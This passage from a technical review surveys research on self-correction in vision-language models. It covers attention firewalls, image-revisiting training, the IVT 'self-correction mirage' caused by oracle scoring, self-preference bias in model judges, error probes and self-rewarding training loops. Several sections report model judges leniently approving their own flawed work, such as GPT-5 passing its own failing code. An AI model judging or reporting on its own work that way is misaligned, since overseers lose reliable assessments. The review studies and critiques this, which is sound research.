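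Models that had not updated gave a result based on the old number 45 points more often than models without the old reasoning. In the bar chart example, such a model would double 30 and answer 60.

The rates in this paper depend heavily on how the old reasoning is presented. Models updated in 14% of cases in the main removal experiment, but in 59% of cases in the pool from which the researchers chose examples for the residual pull test. Comparisons within one experiment are therefore more reliable than the rates themselves.

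### Hiding the old reasoning

Fan and colleagues also devised the Fresh-State Attention Firewall to stop a model from using its old reasoning. It adds a new user message asking the model to answer the question again from the current image. While the model reads this message and writes its reply, the firewall zeroes the model's attention to the old reasoning in every layer. The model can still use the image and the question.

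The block has to cover the new message as well as the reply. Otherwise, information from the old reasoning could reach the reply through the model's internal representation of the message.

In tests on 1,800 cases with five Qwen models, the firewall raised correct updates from 35.28% to 53.61% and reduced old answers from 39.22% to 3.67%. The block seems to be the important part, because the request alone did not reliably increase correct updates in a preliminary test on one of the models.

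But many responses that stopped giving the old answer did not reach the new one. The share that matched neither answer rose from 26% to 43%. When ordinary reflection had produced the right answer, the firewall made 17.6% of the responses wrong. One likely cause is that the researchers limited every reply to 256 tokens, which is short for a model trained to reason at length.

The comparison also omits an obvious baseline, which is to delete the old reasoning and ask again. This might work as well as the firewall or better, since the firewall also hides that reasoning, and every model had solved all of its test questions when it saw the new image without it. The method shows that access to old text causes many of the failures, but a model cannot find the faulty step in reasoning it cannot read, so the method replaces self-correction with a second attempt.

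### Training models to return to the image

Other researchers have tried to train models to keep using the image as they reason. Jian, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Look Again, Think Slowly*, found that after about 300 tokens, attention to the image fell to 20–30% of its initial level in the reasoning models they studied. They also removed the image partway through a response and measured how much this changed the model's predictions for the next token:

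H = (1/√2) √Σ(√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of token i with and without the image. H is 0 if removing the image doesn't change the predictions and 1 if the two sets of predictions have nothing in common. H fell sharply as responses grew longer. OpenVLThinker, which learned to reason partly through reinforcement learning, depended less on the image than the model it was built from did.

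Jian and colleagues argue that the usual training data encourages this. Developers often give a text-only model a description of an image and have it write the reasoning, so the examples never show a return to the image. To build their own data, Jian and colleagues had a text-only model repeatedly query a VLM for visual details as it worked on a problem. They kept only problems that needed more than one exchange and had the text-only model rewrite the exchanges for each problem as one continuous chain of thought.

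They then used GRPO with an extra reward for correct responses:

r = (attention to the image in the second half) / (attention in the first half)

The 7-billion-parameter model, Reflection-V, scored 73.3% on MathVista and 61.3% on MMMU, compared with 68.2% and 54.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its dependence on the image also declined more slowly. Most of the gain came from the new examples. Removing them lowered scores by 2.5 to 5.2 points across five benchmarks, compared with 0.8 to 1.8 points for removing the attention reward.

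The reward's small effect may be fortunate, because a model can increase the ratio by attending less to the image at the start.

Reinforcement learning does not always reduce the use of images. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on games and navigation tasks in which it receives new images as it acts. Average attention to each image token rose by about 5%, and the model became up to 11 points more accurate on simple visual questions about these settings. The part of the model that first processes the image improved little, if at all, so the gain seems to come from better use of the information that part already extracted. Adding a fixed amount of attention to the image in the original model, without this training, reproduced part of the gain.

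The tasks may explain why this result differs from OpenVLThinker's. A model moving through a maze has to use each new image to choose its next step, while a model solving a maths problem can often continue from its own text. In Tang and colleagues' VRRL, the model also receives a new picture after each attempt.

Some methods train models to return to the image without new input. *Look-Back* (2025), which is unrelated to VISCO's LookBack prompt, teaches a model to write a special marker when it should refocus on the image. *VisReflect* (2026) has the model generate internal visual representations that match important regions it saw earlier, instead of repeatedly cropping or enlarging the image.

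Peng, Lv and Hu (2026), in *ReGround*, have the model write what it needs to check, such as whether two lines in a diagram are parallel, and then give it the same image again. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 68,477 examples, for which a larger Qwen model wrote the descriptions of what to check. They then trained it further with GRPO.

To see whether the description mattered, they kept the points at which the model rechecked the image fixed and changed only the instruction.

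| Instruction before the second look (accuracy, %) | MathVista | MathVerse | MathVision | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second look | 68.2 | 35.5 | 27.0 | 64.7 |
| General request to look carefully | 67.4 | 36.1 | 27.2 | 62.6 |
| Model's own description of what to check | 72.0 | 40.0 | 29.8 | 71.5 |
| Larger model's description | 72.4 | 41.2 | 30.5 | 73.3 |

A general request lowered accuracy on two of the four tests, while a specific one raised it on all four. The first row gives the original model's scores, so the gains over it include the effects of training. Comparing the second and third rows is fairer, although the trained model may have handled the general request badly because it was accustomed to specific ones.

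Seeing the image again also helped more than rereading the text. After supervised training alone, a second round of reasoning raised HallusionBench accuracy by 5.0 points with the image and by 2.1 points without it.

The model also had to learn when not to recheck. Its training data included examples with no second look. Without them, the share of questions it rechecked rose from about 32% to 85%, and HallusionBench accuracy fell by 2.5 points. Peng and colleagues attribute this drop to the model changing answers that were already right. In a separate test of different rewards, accuracy was highest when the model rechecked about 45% of questions.

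The main experiments for Reflection-V and ReGround do not include an image swap. The models' higher scores show that the training helped, but a swap would test more directly whether the models now correct their reasoning when it conflicts with the image.

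## Re-scoring a correction loop without the answer key

VRRL trained models to revise an answer after seeing it drawn on the image. Tripathy and Krishnan (2026) tried a similar idea with boxes in *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage*. Their method, Iterative Visual Thinking (IVT), seemed to gain 2.4 points over a single attempt, but they found that the gain existed only because the scoring used the correct answer.

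### Drawing and scoring a box

The model receives a photograph and a description of one object in it, such as a blue vase, and gives the coordinates of a box around that object. A program draws the box on the photograph and shows the result to the model, which revises the box. This happens twice, so the model gives three boxes in all.

The score for a box is its intersection over union (IoU) with the correct one:

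IoU = (area inside both boxes) / (area inside at least one box)

Suppose the correct box is 100 pixels square and the model's box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. If the model's box is 40 pixels off, the IoU falls to 0.43. *Modeling Context in Referring Expressions* (2016) counts a box as correct if its IoU is above 0.5, and the accuracy figures for IVT use the same cut-off.

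### Training on the model's own mistakes

Tripathy and Krishnan trained Qwen3-VL-4B on about 2,400 examples. For SFT, they had another VLM write reasoning that led from each box the untrained model had drawn to a better one. They then used GRPO with IoU as the reward.

When the examples started from artificially spoiled boxes instead of the model's own, the model learned to produce a bad box first. It was probably just imitating the examples, which showed a bad box followed by a good one. In the Octopus experiments, by contrast, the reward had favoured early errors.

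A model with this habit can look good at self-correction. Suppose it got 80% of boxes right before training, but now starts at 50% and reaches 75% after revising. Revision adds 25 points, but the model is still 5 points worse than before training. Starting boxes that the model drew itself do less harm because it would have drawn them anyway. After SFT, the model's first boxes were right 79.6% of the time, the same as the untrained model's with an ordinary prompt.

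### How the gain arose

The reported accuracy was 82.0%, compared with 79.6% for one attempt by the untrained model. The 82.0% comes from scoring only whichever of the three boxes overlapped most with the correct one. A deployed system can't use this method, called oracle selection, because it doesn't have the correct box.

Scoring only the best box a model produces can never show a loss. If its three successive boxes have IoUs of 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40, the score is 0.70, even though the model has turned a right answer into a wrong one. The measured break rate is therefore always zero, and even a model that moved its boxes at random could appear to improve. The break rate was also always zero in the early text experiments whose gains Huang and colleagues traced to the use of an answer key.

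Faulty labels can add to the effect. *Revisiting Referring Expression Comprehension Evaluation in the Era of Large Multimodal Models* (2024) found descriptions that fit several objects in RefCOCOg, one of the three collections used for IVT. If a description fits two vases and the model marks one and then the other, oracle selection gives it credit whichever vase the annotator meant.

Tripathy and Krishnan scored the same boxes again under rules that a deployed system could follow:

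| Box that counts (accuracy, %) | Untrained | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| First box, stopping at once | 41.4 | 79.6 | 79.4 |
| Last box | 17.0 | 64.0 | 73.9 |
| Best stopping rule | 41.8 | 68.5 | 75.6 |
| Best of the three, chosen with the correct answer | 48.7 | 82.0 | 82.0 |

The stopping rules end the loop when successive boxes overlap enough or the box barely moves. They need no labels, but a box can settle in the wrong place. For both trained models, the best usable policy was not to revise.

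The percentages also put limits on the fix and break rates. After SFT, 402 of the 505 first boxes were right, and 414 cases had a right box somewhere among the three, so the revisions fixed at most 12 of the 103 wrong boxes. Only 323 of the last boxes were right, so the revisions must have broken at least 79 right ones. The fix rate was therefore at most 12% and the break rate at least 20%, but the fix rate had to be almost four times the break rate to keep accuracy from falling. After GRPO, the break rate was at least 7%, which would have required a fix rate of about 27%, but the actual fix rate was at most 12.5%.

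The prompt for the multi-step task lowered the accuracy of the untrained model's first box, which it gave before seeing any drawn box, from 79.6% to 41.4%. The program often couldn't read the model's last box, and using the last readable one instead raised accuracy from 17.0% to 48.7%. A program can recognise an unreadable box without knowing the correct one, although Tripathy and Krishnan treat this substitution as a partial use of the answer key.

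### The earlier version and the effect of GRPO

An earlier version of the paper concluded that IVT works, with SFT improving accuracy and GRPO making the revisions more stable. But in its own results, the average IoU after SFT fell from 0.716 to 0.632 and then to 0.576 over the two revisions, and 63.4% of boxes ended up worse than they started.

The two versions give different figures for how much GRPO reduced this damage, and the smaller reduction, about threefold, is the safer one. In the earlier version, the average loss of IoU over both revisions fell from 0.140 to 0.029, almost fivefold. In the later version's full results, it fell from 0.140 to 0.045, about threefold. The loss of accuracy also fell about threefold, from 15.6 points to 5.5. The SFT figures are the same in both versions, so only the GRPO results differ, and they may come from different training runs.

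GRPO seems mainly to have taught the model not to change its boxes. According to the earlier version, revision improved 11.9% of boxes before GRPO and 11.3% after it, while the share that stayed about the same rose from 24.8% to 64.0%.

The remaining revisions helped a little where the first box was poor. Boxes that started with an IoU below 0.5 rose from an average of 0.108 to 0.149, still far too low to count as right. Boxes that started at 0.75 or above fell from 0.920 to 0.868, and because there were about three times as many of them, the overall average fell.

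### Why no rule found the better box

In a few cases, the model did draw a better box after its first. Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, gives a way to work out how much a rule for choosing among attempts can gain from such cases. If the rule can judge every case,

gain = Rq − AB

As before, A is the accuracy of the first answer and B is the break rate. R is the share of cases where the first answer is wrong but another attempt is right, and q is the share of those cases that the rule gets right. For IVT after SFT, R is 2.4% and A is 79.6%. Even a rule that corrected every recoverable case would gain nothing if it also broke 3% of the right first answers.

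Hu's experiments with text-only models show that a reliable check can close much of a larger gap between the accuracy of the first answer and that of the best available answer. On a set of programming problems, the first answer was right 72.3% of the time, and at least one of five answers was right 84.1% of the time. When the model chose among its own answers, it replaced 199 wrong answers with right ones and 98 right answers with wrong ones, a gain of 3.5 points. Running each problem's public tests instead fixed 235 wrong answers and spoiled no right ones, a gain of 8.1 points.

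IVT had no such test, so Tripathy and Krishnan tried using the model's own confidence instead. They drew each box on the image in translucent red, asked the model whether it was correct, and calculated its probability of answering yes. One rule stopped at the first box whose probability passed a threshold, and another took the box with the highest probability. Neither recovered the gain, because confidence had a correlation of only about 0.22 with IoU, which means it explains about 5% of the variation in box quality.

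A similar yes/no check had worked in the object-naming test by Liao and colleagues, where a person had outlined the object and the model only had to judge its name. Judging a box requires the model to see where the lines fall, and small VLMs can be surprisingly bad at this. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning GUI Grounding with Spatial Reasoning from Visual Feedback*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a black cursor was inside a red box on a white background. It did well when the box was near the centre of the image but poorly towards the edges. (This is not the team behind the Wrong-Think test.)

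Tripathy and Krishnan also tested whether IVT's revisions depended on the drawn box's position. They kept the text of the model's first answer the same and changed only the box in the picture it received next. The picture showed either the model's own box, the correct box, or the correct box mirrored through the centre of the image. A model that interpreted the picture correctly would keep the correct box and move away from the mirrored one, at least when the object wasn't near the centre. Instead, the model responded more to the presence of a box than to its position.

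The text still contained the model's original coordinates, so the model may have trusted them over the picture, much as models trusted their old reasoning in the VisualSwap test. Either way, the drawing didn't give the model a reliable reason to change its answer.

### Comparison with loops scored on their final answer

Some gains from visual feedback occur without oracle scoring, as in VRRL's mazes, where Tang and colleagues scored only the final path. The models' first paths on the larger mazes were right less than 30% of the time, which left far more to fix than in IVT. Errors in a drawn path are also easier to see than a slightly misplaced box.

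In the main experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a model finds a button or icon on a screenshot by moving a cursor. It sees the cursor after each move and decides when to stop, and only the final position counts. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 88.8% with a single answer but 36.3% when allowed up to ten moves. After training, it scored 93.9% but moved the cursor more than once in only 0.5% of cases, so those extra moves can account for at most half a percentage point of the gain.

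On a harder test with large, crowded screens, the trained model moved more than once in 9.4% of cases. Cropping the screenshot around the first guess and having the model point again produced a bigger gain on this test, raising accuracy from 45.3% to 56.5%. The crop shows the model detail it couldn't see before, whereas IVT returns the same photograph with a box on it.

IVT's failure is also a narrow result, covering one small model, one task, two revisions and 505 test cases. At that sample size, an accuracy near 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the fall to 64.0% after SFT is clear, but the difference between 79.6% and 79.4% is too small to distinguish from chance. The confidence test used a single wording and had the model judge its own boxes. A larger model or a separately trained verifier might choose better.

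### Questions to ask about a reported gain

Tripathy and Krishnan propose that researchers report accuracy under fixed rules that need no labels, and state separately how far it falls short of oracle selection. Kamoi and colleagues had already published a checklist for designing self-correction experiments. For a reader, these rules and the problems found in other studies suggest several questions:

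- **Could a deployed system have chosen the answer that was scored?** It could use the last answer, or the one at which the model decided to stop. It could not use the best of three boxes. Sherlock passes this test because its score comes from the answer after three compulsory rounds.
- **Did the researchers fix the stopping rule before the test?** Trying several rules on the test cases and reporting the best also uses the correct answers, though less directly. The "best stopping rule" figures for IVT have this advantage and still fall short of a single attempt.
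- **Is the baseline the model's best single attempt?** IVT's last box after GRPO was right 73.9% of the time. That looks like a gain of more than 30 points over the untrained model's first box in the loop, but it is a loss of almost 6 points against the same model with an ordinary prompt.
- **Would the same effort have helped without a loop?** In the earlier version of the IVT paper, GRPO on single boxes reached 80.0%. For loops that produce several answers, majority voting is often the harder baseline, as it was in the self-verification tests.
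- **How many wrong answers did revision fix, and how many right ones did it break?** A net gain alone doesn't show this.
- **Did training make the first answers worse?** The researchers behind *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* check for this, but they point out that a model that stubbornly keeps its wrong answers would also pass. First-answer accuracy therefore needs to appear alongside the fix rate.
- **How many cases does the gain represent?** IVT's 2.4 points were 12 cases out of 505. A significance test would not make them more convincing, because oracle selection can only add right answers to those the model had at first.

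## Do models judge their own work more leniently?

The model in the IVT experiments could not tell which of its own boxes was best, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored far lower on MMRefine when it reviewed its own solutions than when it reviewed GPT-4o's. Leniency could explain both results, but other problems look the same from outside. Suppose a VLM has read a bar at 60 as 40 and then approves its own solution. There are at least three possible reasons:

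- It has a self-preference bias, so it rates the solution higher than an equally flawed one from another model.
- It overlooks the error because the claim is in its own text. If a user had written that the bar was at 40, the model would have objected.
- It lacks the knowledge to see the error. It reads the bar as 40 every time and would approve the claim whoever made it.

Hiding the author's identity might reduce self-preference, and moving the claim into a user's message might help a model that overlooks errors in its own text. Neither change would help a model that keeps misreading a bar in a chart. Leniency may also be unrelated to authorship, since the critic models tested in VISCO tended not to mark steps as wrong even when reviewing other models' answers.

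### Self-preference in judges of image descriptions

A model may rate its own work highly because the work is good, not because the model is biased. To allow for this, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, compared the scores each model gave its own work with the scores other models gave the same work. Twelve VLMs each wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 images. Every model then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human-written reference captions for comparison and once without.

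The researchers first put the judges on a common scale, so that a strict judge and a generous one were comparable. Let z(i, j) be judge j's average score for model i's captions on that scale. The self-preference score of model i is then

[z(i, i) − average of z(i, j) over all judges] / (standard deviation of z(i, j) over all judges)

A positive score means the model rated its own captions higher than the average judge did. With 12 judges, the score cannot exceed about 3.3. It measures how unusual the model's rating is, so a small overestimate can produce a high score if the other judges agree closely.

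| Model (self-preference score) | Without reference captions | With reference captions |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.03 | 3.02 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.84 | 2.64 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 1.83 | 1.19 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.26 | 2.36 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.12 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 0.55 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 0.86 | 2.62 |

All 12 models had positive scores in both settings. InternVL2.5-8B had the highest, close to the maximum. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the lowest with references, but only because LLaVA-1.5 rated Qwen's captions so harshly that the standard deviation grew. Without LLaVA-1.5 among the judges, Qwen's score was 0.93, so GPT-4o is the clearer case of low bias.

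Giving the judge a reference answer lowered the score for some models but raised it for others. Molmo's rose from the lowest in the table to one of the highest.

The measure does not separate favouritism from repeated misperception. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro described some wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who was not in the picture. Most judges scored the caption below their usual level, but Gemini gave it full marks. Gemini may have mistaken the wood for beehives both times, though Koyama and colleagues present the score as self-preference. The experiment covers only captions, and the researchers caution that it does not directly show the same bias in other tasks, such as answering questions about images.

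### Why judges of text favour their own answers

Research on text-only tasks offers a possible cause. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) compared models' choices between two responses with people's. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own response, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred another model's. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest bias among the eight models tested.

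They then looked at perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model. Most of the six open-weight judges favoured low-perplexity responses more than people did, and this preference was about as strong when another model had written the response. On this account, a judge favours its own text because that text is familiar. But the researchers could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the most biased model, so they did not test the explanation on it.

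Later text-only results suggest that familiarity is only part of the reason models prefer their own work. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had another model rewrite two models' responses in the same style. This reduced Llama 3.1 8B's excess preference for its own responses, measured against a panel of stronger judges, from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tests models as judges on criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a test. GPT-5 wrongly judged that its own code had passed 38% of the tests it failed, compared with about 2% for code from unrelated models. Some of the gap arises because strong models' mistakes are harder to spot. But even on tests that both GPT-5 and a comparison model had failed, GPT-5 was 5 to 12 times as likely to approve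 its own code as it was to approve the other model's.

Familiarity does not seem to explain all of the bias. Even in the most predictable quarter of programs, those with the lowest perplexity, judges were 1.48 times as likely to overlook failures in their own code as in code they had not written. The bias was also stronger when a judge recognised the code as its own. But a model that misunderstood a problem when writing the code may make the same mistake when judging it, so these ratios may not measure favouritism alone.

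Other researchers attribute most of the apparent bias to hard questions, where a judge that cannot tell which answer is right may pick its own wrong answer by chance. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeats the experiments of four well-known papers and finds that this uncertainty accounts for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compares 20 judges on pairs of equally good responses. Eight favour their own responses, nine favour the other model's and three show almost no preference.

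Telling models who produced a piece of work can still bias their ratings, even when they show no overall self-preference without that label. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten recent models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then rated one another's choices. Because they all used the list's wording, no model could recognise its own style. The study found no overall self-preference after adjusting for quality and strictness and excluding two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. But all ten models rated a selection higher when the prompt called it "your own" than when the prompt attributed it to another language model. The average difference was about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, whether or not the label was true. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) also finds more lenient ratings when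 an earlier turn attributes the output to the judge, though the effect is weaker and less consistent in question answering.

### The same error in a user's message

Failing to correct an error while continuing an answer is different from rating the answer too highly. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) used text-only tasks to test whether models correct an error less often when it appears in their own response than when it appears in the user's message. The simplest task asked what 1 + 1 equals and supplied the wrong answer, 3. Tsui put the answer either in the user's message with the question or in the model's response, which the model then continued. Harder tasks used faulty solutions to maths questions, some with planted errors and some with errors that models had made.

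The blind spot compares how often the model reached the right answer in the two cases:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own response) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model corrects 80% of the errors in a user's message but only 28% of those in its own response, its blind spot is 65%, because the second rate is 65% lower than the first. The average blind spot for 14 open-weight models was 64.5%. The models evidently knew how to correct many of the errors they left in their own responses.

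The result does not show that the models were more lenient because the work was their own. When the error is in the user's message, the model also gets a new turn and has to reply, whereas a model that has already written "3" can stop. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate these effects and therefore attributes the difference to conversational role, not authorship. Every test case also contained an error, so the experiment did not measure how often the models would reject a correct statement from a user.

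The 64.5% is also not an estimate of how often models miss errors in ordinary use. Tsui collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them in a user's message. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They had the knowledge to catch at least that share, and possibly more, because missing an error in a user's message does not prove that they lacked the knowledge. Still, they missed about nine in ten, so moving text into a new message may help much less with natural errors than with planted ones.

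Training data seems to explain much of the blind spot. Words such as "wait" and "however", which often introduce a correction, were almost absent from ordinary instruction data but common in data from reasoning models. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and when Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot of non-reasoning models by 89%.

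These remedies have not worked as well with images, where the text alone may not reveal an error. Reasoning VLMs lost more accuracy than their instruct counterparts in VisualSwap, and adding "Wait" fixed few errors in the Octopus experiments.

### Moving a claim out of the model's thoughts

A model can also avoid an error without pointing it out. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026; not the team behind *Beyond the Surface*) inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into models' reasoning on text-only tasks. They kept the tasks on which a model had failed to reject the claim, then asked the model to audit its reasoning. In some versions, before asking for the audit, they repeated the identical claim as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in the system's memory.

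The strongest relabelling raised explicit correction by 23 to 93 percentage points in the 10 of 12 combinations of model and task where the increase was statistically significant. A correction counted as explicit only if the model identified the claim and rejected it. The effect on final answers was much smaller:

| Where the false claim appeared (30 maths problems per model, %) | Rejected the claim explicitly | Right final answer |
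|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, own thoughts only | 16.7 | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, also in memory | 70.0 | 80.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, own thoughts only | 0.0 | 70.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, also in a tool's output | 3.3 | 86.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, also in memory | 86.7 | 56.7 |

When the claim appeared only in its thoughts, Llama never explicitly rejected it but still reached the right answer 70% of the time by silently working out the correct value. When the claim also appeared in memory, Llama usually rejected it but got fewer final answers right. With only 30 problems, none of the differences in final answers was statistically significant. Relabelling made errors visible, which could help a person reading the reasoning, but it did not reliably improve accuracy.

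Repeating the claim also shows the model which statement to check. To test whether this alone was enough, Chen and colleagues repeated the claim within Qwen's own reasoning. Explicit correction rose by only 6.7 points, so the new role mattered as well. But a real self-correction loop would first have to find the false claim, a problem the researchers leave unsolved.

The repeated claims were all false, so the experiment does not show whether models would also start rejecting true ones. That risk is real for VLMs, since adding "but" after a true statement lowered their accuracy in the Wrong-Think study. An outside role also doesn't always make a model sceptical. Qwen adopted a false claim from memory in only 3.3% of cases by default, but in 70% when prompted to trust the memory without checking.

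### Internal signs that a model can correct an answer

A lenient verdict or a missing objection doesn't show whether the model had internal information that its answer was wrong. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, looked for such information in two models working on text-only tasks. The main model, Gemma 3 27B, answered 7,227 general-knowledge questions without writing out any reasoning. It then saw each answer again, judged whether it was correct and gave a second answer.

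Gemma approved 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose from 75.5% to 79.2%, so it must have fixed at least 15% of its errors. It was better at detecting wrong answers supplied by the researchers, especially implausible ones. This difference doesn't necessarily show leniency towards its own work. Gemma's own errors were the answers it had found most likely, so they would be hard for it to reject even if it had no preference for its own answers.

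The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on activations taken just after the end of the answer, before the model had read the request to check it. The probe was better than Gemma's stated confidence at predicting which wrong answers Gemma would reject. The activations therefore contained some information about the error that was missing from the stated confidence.

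The probe also helped predict which errors Gemma would fix. Gemma changed 856 wrong answers, and roughly a third of the new answers were right. Stated confidence and the other visible signals could not predict which ones, scoring 0.475 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the probe scored 0.614. The probe's score is too low to identify individual fixable errors reliably, but it suggests that Gemma's activations partly distinguish errors it can fix from those it cannot. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe scored 0.774, compared with 0.568 for the visible signals.

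A developer could use such a probe to request a revision only when it is likely to succeed, which might keep the model from changing right answers to wrong ones. The developer would need access to the model's activations and questions with known answers to train the probe. The probe would also need testing on longer reasoning, because an error in the middle of a chain of thought may affect the activations differently from a wrong fact at the end.

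### Carrying the results over to images

How predictable a VLM finds an answer depends on both the answer's wording and what the model perceives. A model that misreads a bar as 40 may find "sales were 40" predictable because of its style, its content or both. To measure self-preference separately, researchers could give a judge solutions from different models that all contain the same misreading and have been rewritten in one style. Human annotations would show which steps were wrong, and asking the judge to read the bar afresh would show whether it could see the error.

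Testing the blind spot would require placing the same misreading in either the model's response or a user's message, with the image unchanged. VisualSwap comes close, since a user's request to check the image restored much of the lost accuracy. But the old reasoning stayed in the model's turn, so the experiment varied who asked for the check while the claim always came from the model. A full test would also include correct readings, to measure how often switching the role they appear in makes the model reject them.

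Probes would need a similar control. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) finds that expectations from language can override visual evidence in five VLMs, so a probe might detect only that an answer sounds plausible. Researchers could test for this by keeping the answer the same and swapping in an image that makes it false. If the prediction stayed the same, the probe would probably not be measuring whether the answer matched the image. The weak link between confidence and box quality in IVT does not settle this question for probes, because that test used the model's yes/no response and not its internal activations.

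### Whether a separate critic avoids the problem

A separate critic receives the solution as outside input, so it should be less prone to the blind spot. Tsui suggests that multi-agent systems may partly avoid the problem for this reason. But a copy of the same model could have the same advantage if it reviewed the solution in a new conversation. The stronger reason to use a different model is that it may have information the first one lacks.

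How many errors a critic catches depends partly on whether it makes the same mistakes as the solver. Suppose each misreads 20 of 100 charts. If they misread the same charts in the same way, the critic catches none of the solver's errors. If their errors are independent, the critic correctly reads 16 of the 20 charts the solver misread, but it also misreads 16 of the 80 that the solver got right. Always accepting the critic's reading would fix 16 answers and break 16. A critic that misread only 5% of charts would fix 19 and break 4. Independent errors are easier to detect, but the critic must also be more accurate than the solver for its corrections to help overall.

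Models with different names can still make the same mistakes, and a judge may favour models related to it. Koyama and colleagues tested four VLMs built on Qwen language models and found that the judge favoured the other model's captions in 9 of 12 pairings. LLaVA-1.5 also favoured two later LLaVA models, possibly because they share components and training data. Pombal and colleagues found that judges favoured models from their own family on text-only tasks too. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews earlier work reporting that judges favour models that behave similarly to them.

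Even unrelated VLMs may share a tendency to overvalue informative answers, which *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) links to VLM judges' heavy reliance on text. A critic with this tendency could approve a detailed answer based on a misread chart, whether the answer was its own or another model's.

One response is to use several critics. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends a majority vote that leaves out any judge related to the model under review. In Pombal and colleagues' text-only tests, a committee from five model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Including accurate judges helped more than including judges from different families.

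Koyama and colleagues combined five VLMs into one judge of image captions. The individual models had scored 1.05 to 3.03 for their own captions, and on the same scale the combined judge gave those captions between −0.90 and 0.67. It matched human ratings slightly better than GPT-4o alone on one set of captions and slightly worse on another. Koyama and colleagues used human ratings to set each model's weight, so the combined judge relied on an outside check from the start.

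## Training loops in which the model supplies its own reward

Most images come without human ratings or the known answers that R3V needs. A developer can still train a VLM on unlabelled photographs and charts by having the model write questions about them, answer those questions and reward its own answers. Sherlock also used no labels in its last two training rounds, but only after supervised training. Unless something outside the model checks the answers, the model's mistakes or self-preference bias can feed back into training.

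### Agreement as a reward

Thawakar, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLMM*, trained a VLM on about 6,000 images of charts, diagrams and geometric figures, without using any of the questions or answers that came with them. The same model plays two roles, each with its own small set of added weights. At each step:

1. The proposer looks at an image and writes a question about it.
2. The solver answers the question five times.
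3. A program counts how often each answer occurs and calculates the rewards.

Each of the solver's five answers earns p^0.7, where p is the share of the five that give that answer, minus a small penalty for length. Suppose the proposer asks how much sales rose in the bar chart with sales of 60 in 2019 and 70 in 2020, and the solver answers 30, 30, 30, 10 and 25. The three answers of 30, which come from misreading the first bar as 40, earn 0.70 each before the length penalty. The right answer, 10, earns 0.32, the same as 25.

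The proposer's reward depends on how widely the answers spread. Thawakar and colleagues measure this with entropy, H = −Σ p log p, which is 0 if all five answers match and 1.61 if all five differ. The reward is

r = exp[−(H − 0.90)² / (2 × 0.35²)]

The proposer earns 0.04 when all five of the solver's answers match, 0.13 when all five differ, and 0.99 when three match and the other two differ from them, as in the example. This steers the proposer towards questions of medium difficulty, which should teach the solver more than trivial or impossible ones. But when only three of the five answers match, at least two must be wrong, so the proposer earns most for questions on which agreement is a fairly weak guide to the correct answer.

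### Gains on benchmarks with known answers

Thawakar and colleagues measured the effect on eight benchmarks that do have answer keys. They also tried a simpler reward, majority voting, which gives no partial credit to less common answers.

| Benchmark (accuracy, %) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Majority-vote reward | EvoLMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 84.0 | 84.6 | 86.7 |
| MathVista | 68.5 | 68.9 | 70.5 |
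| MathVision | 23.9 | 22.5 | 24.8 |
| MathVerse | 43.8 | 42.1 | 44.9 |
| InfographicVQA | 80.4 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| AI2D | 82.6 | 82.2 | 83.4 |
| ScienceQA | 88.3 | 88.0 | 89.5 |
| MMMU | 51.1 | 50.8 | 52.0 |

EvoLMM gained 2 to 3 points on ChartQA and MathVista and about 1 point or less on most of the other benchmarks, for an average of 1.3. The largest gain was on ChartQA, which also supplied about a sixth of the training images. A 72-billion-parameter version gained slightly more, 1.5 points on average, so the method is not limited to small models. The majority-vote reward lowered accuracy on five of the eight benchmarks.

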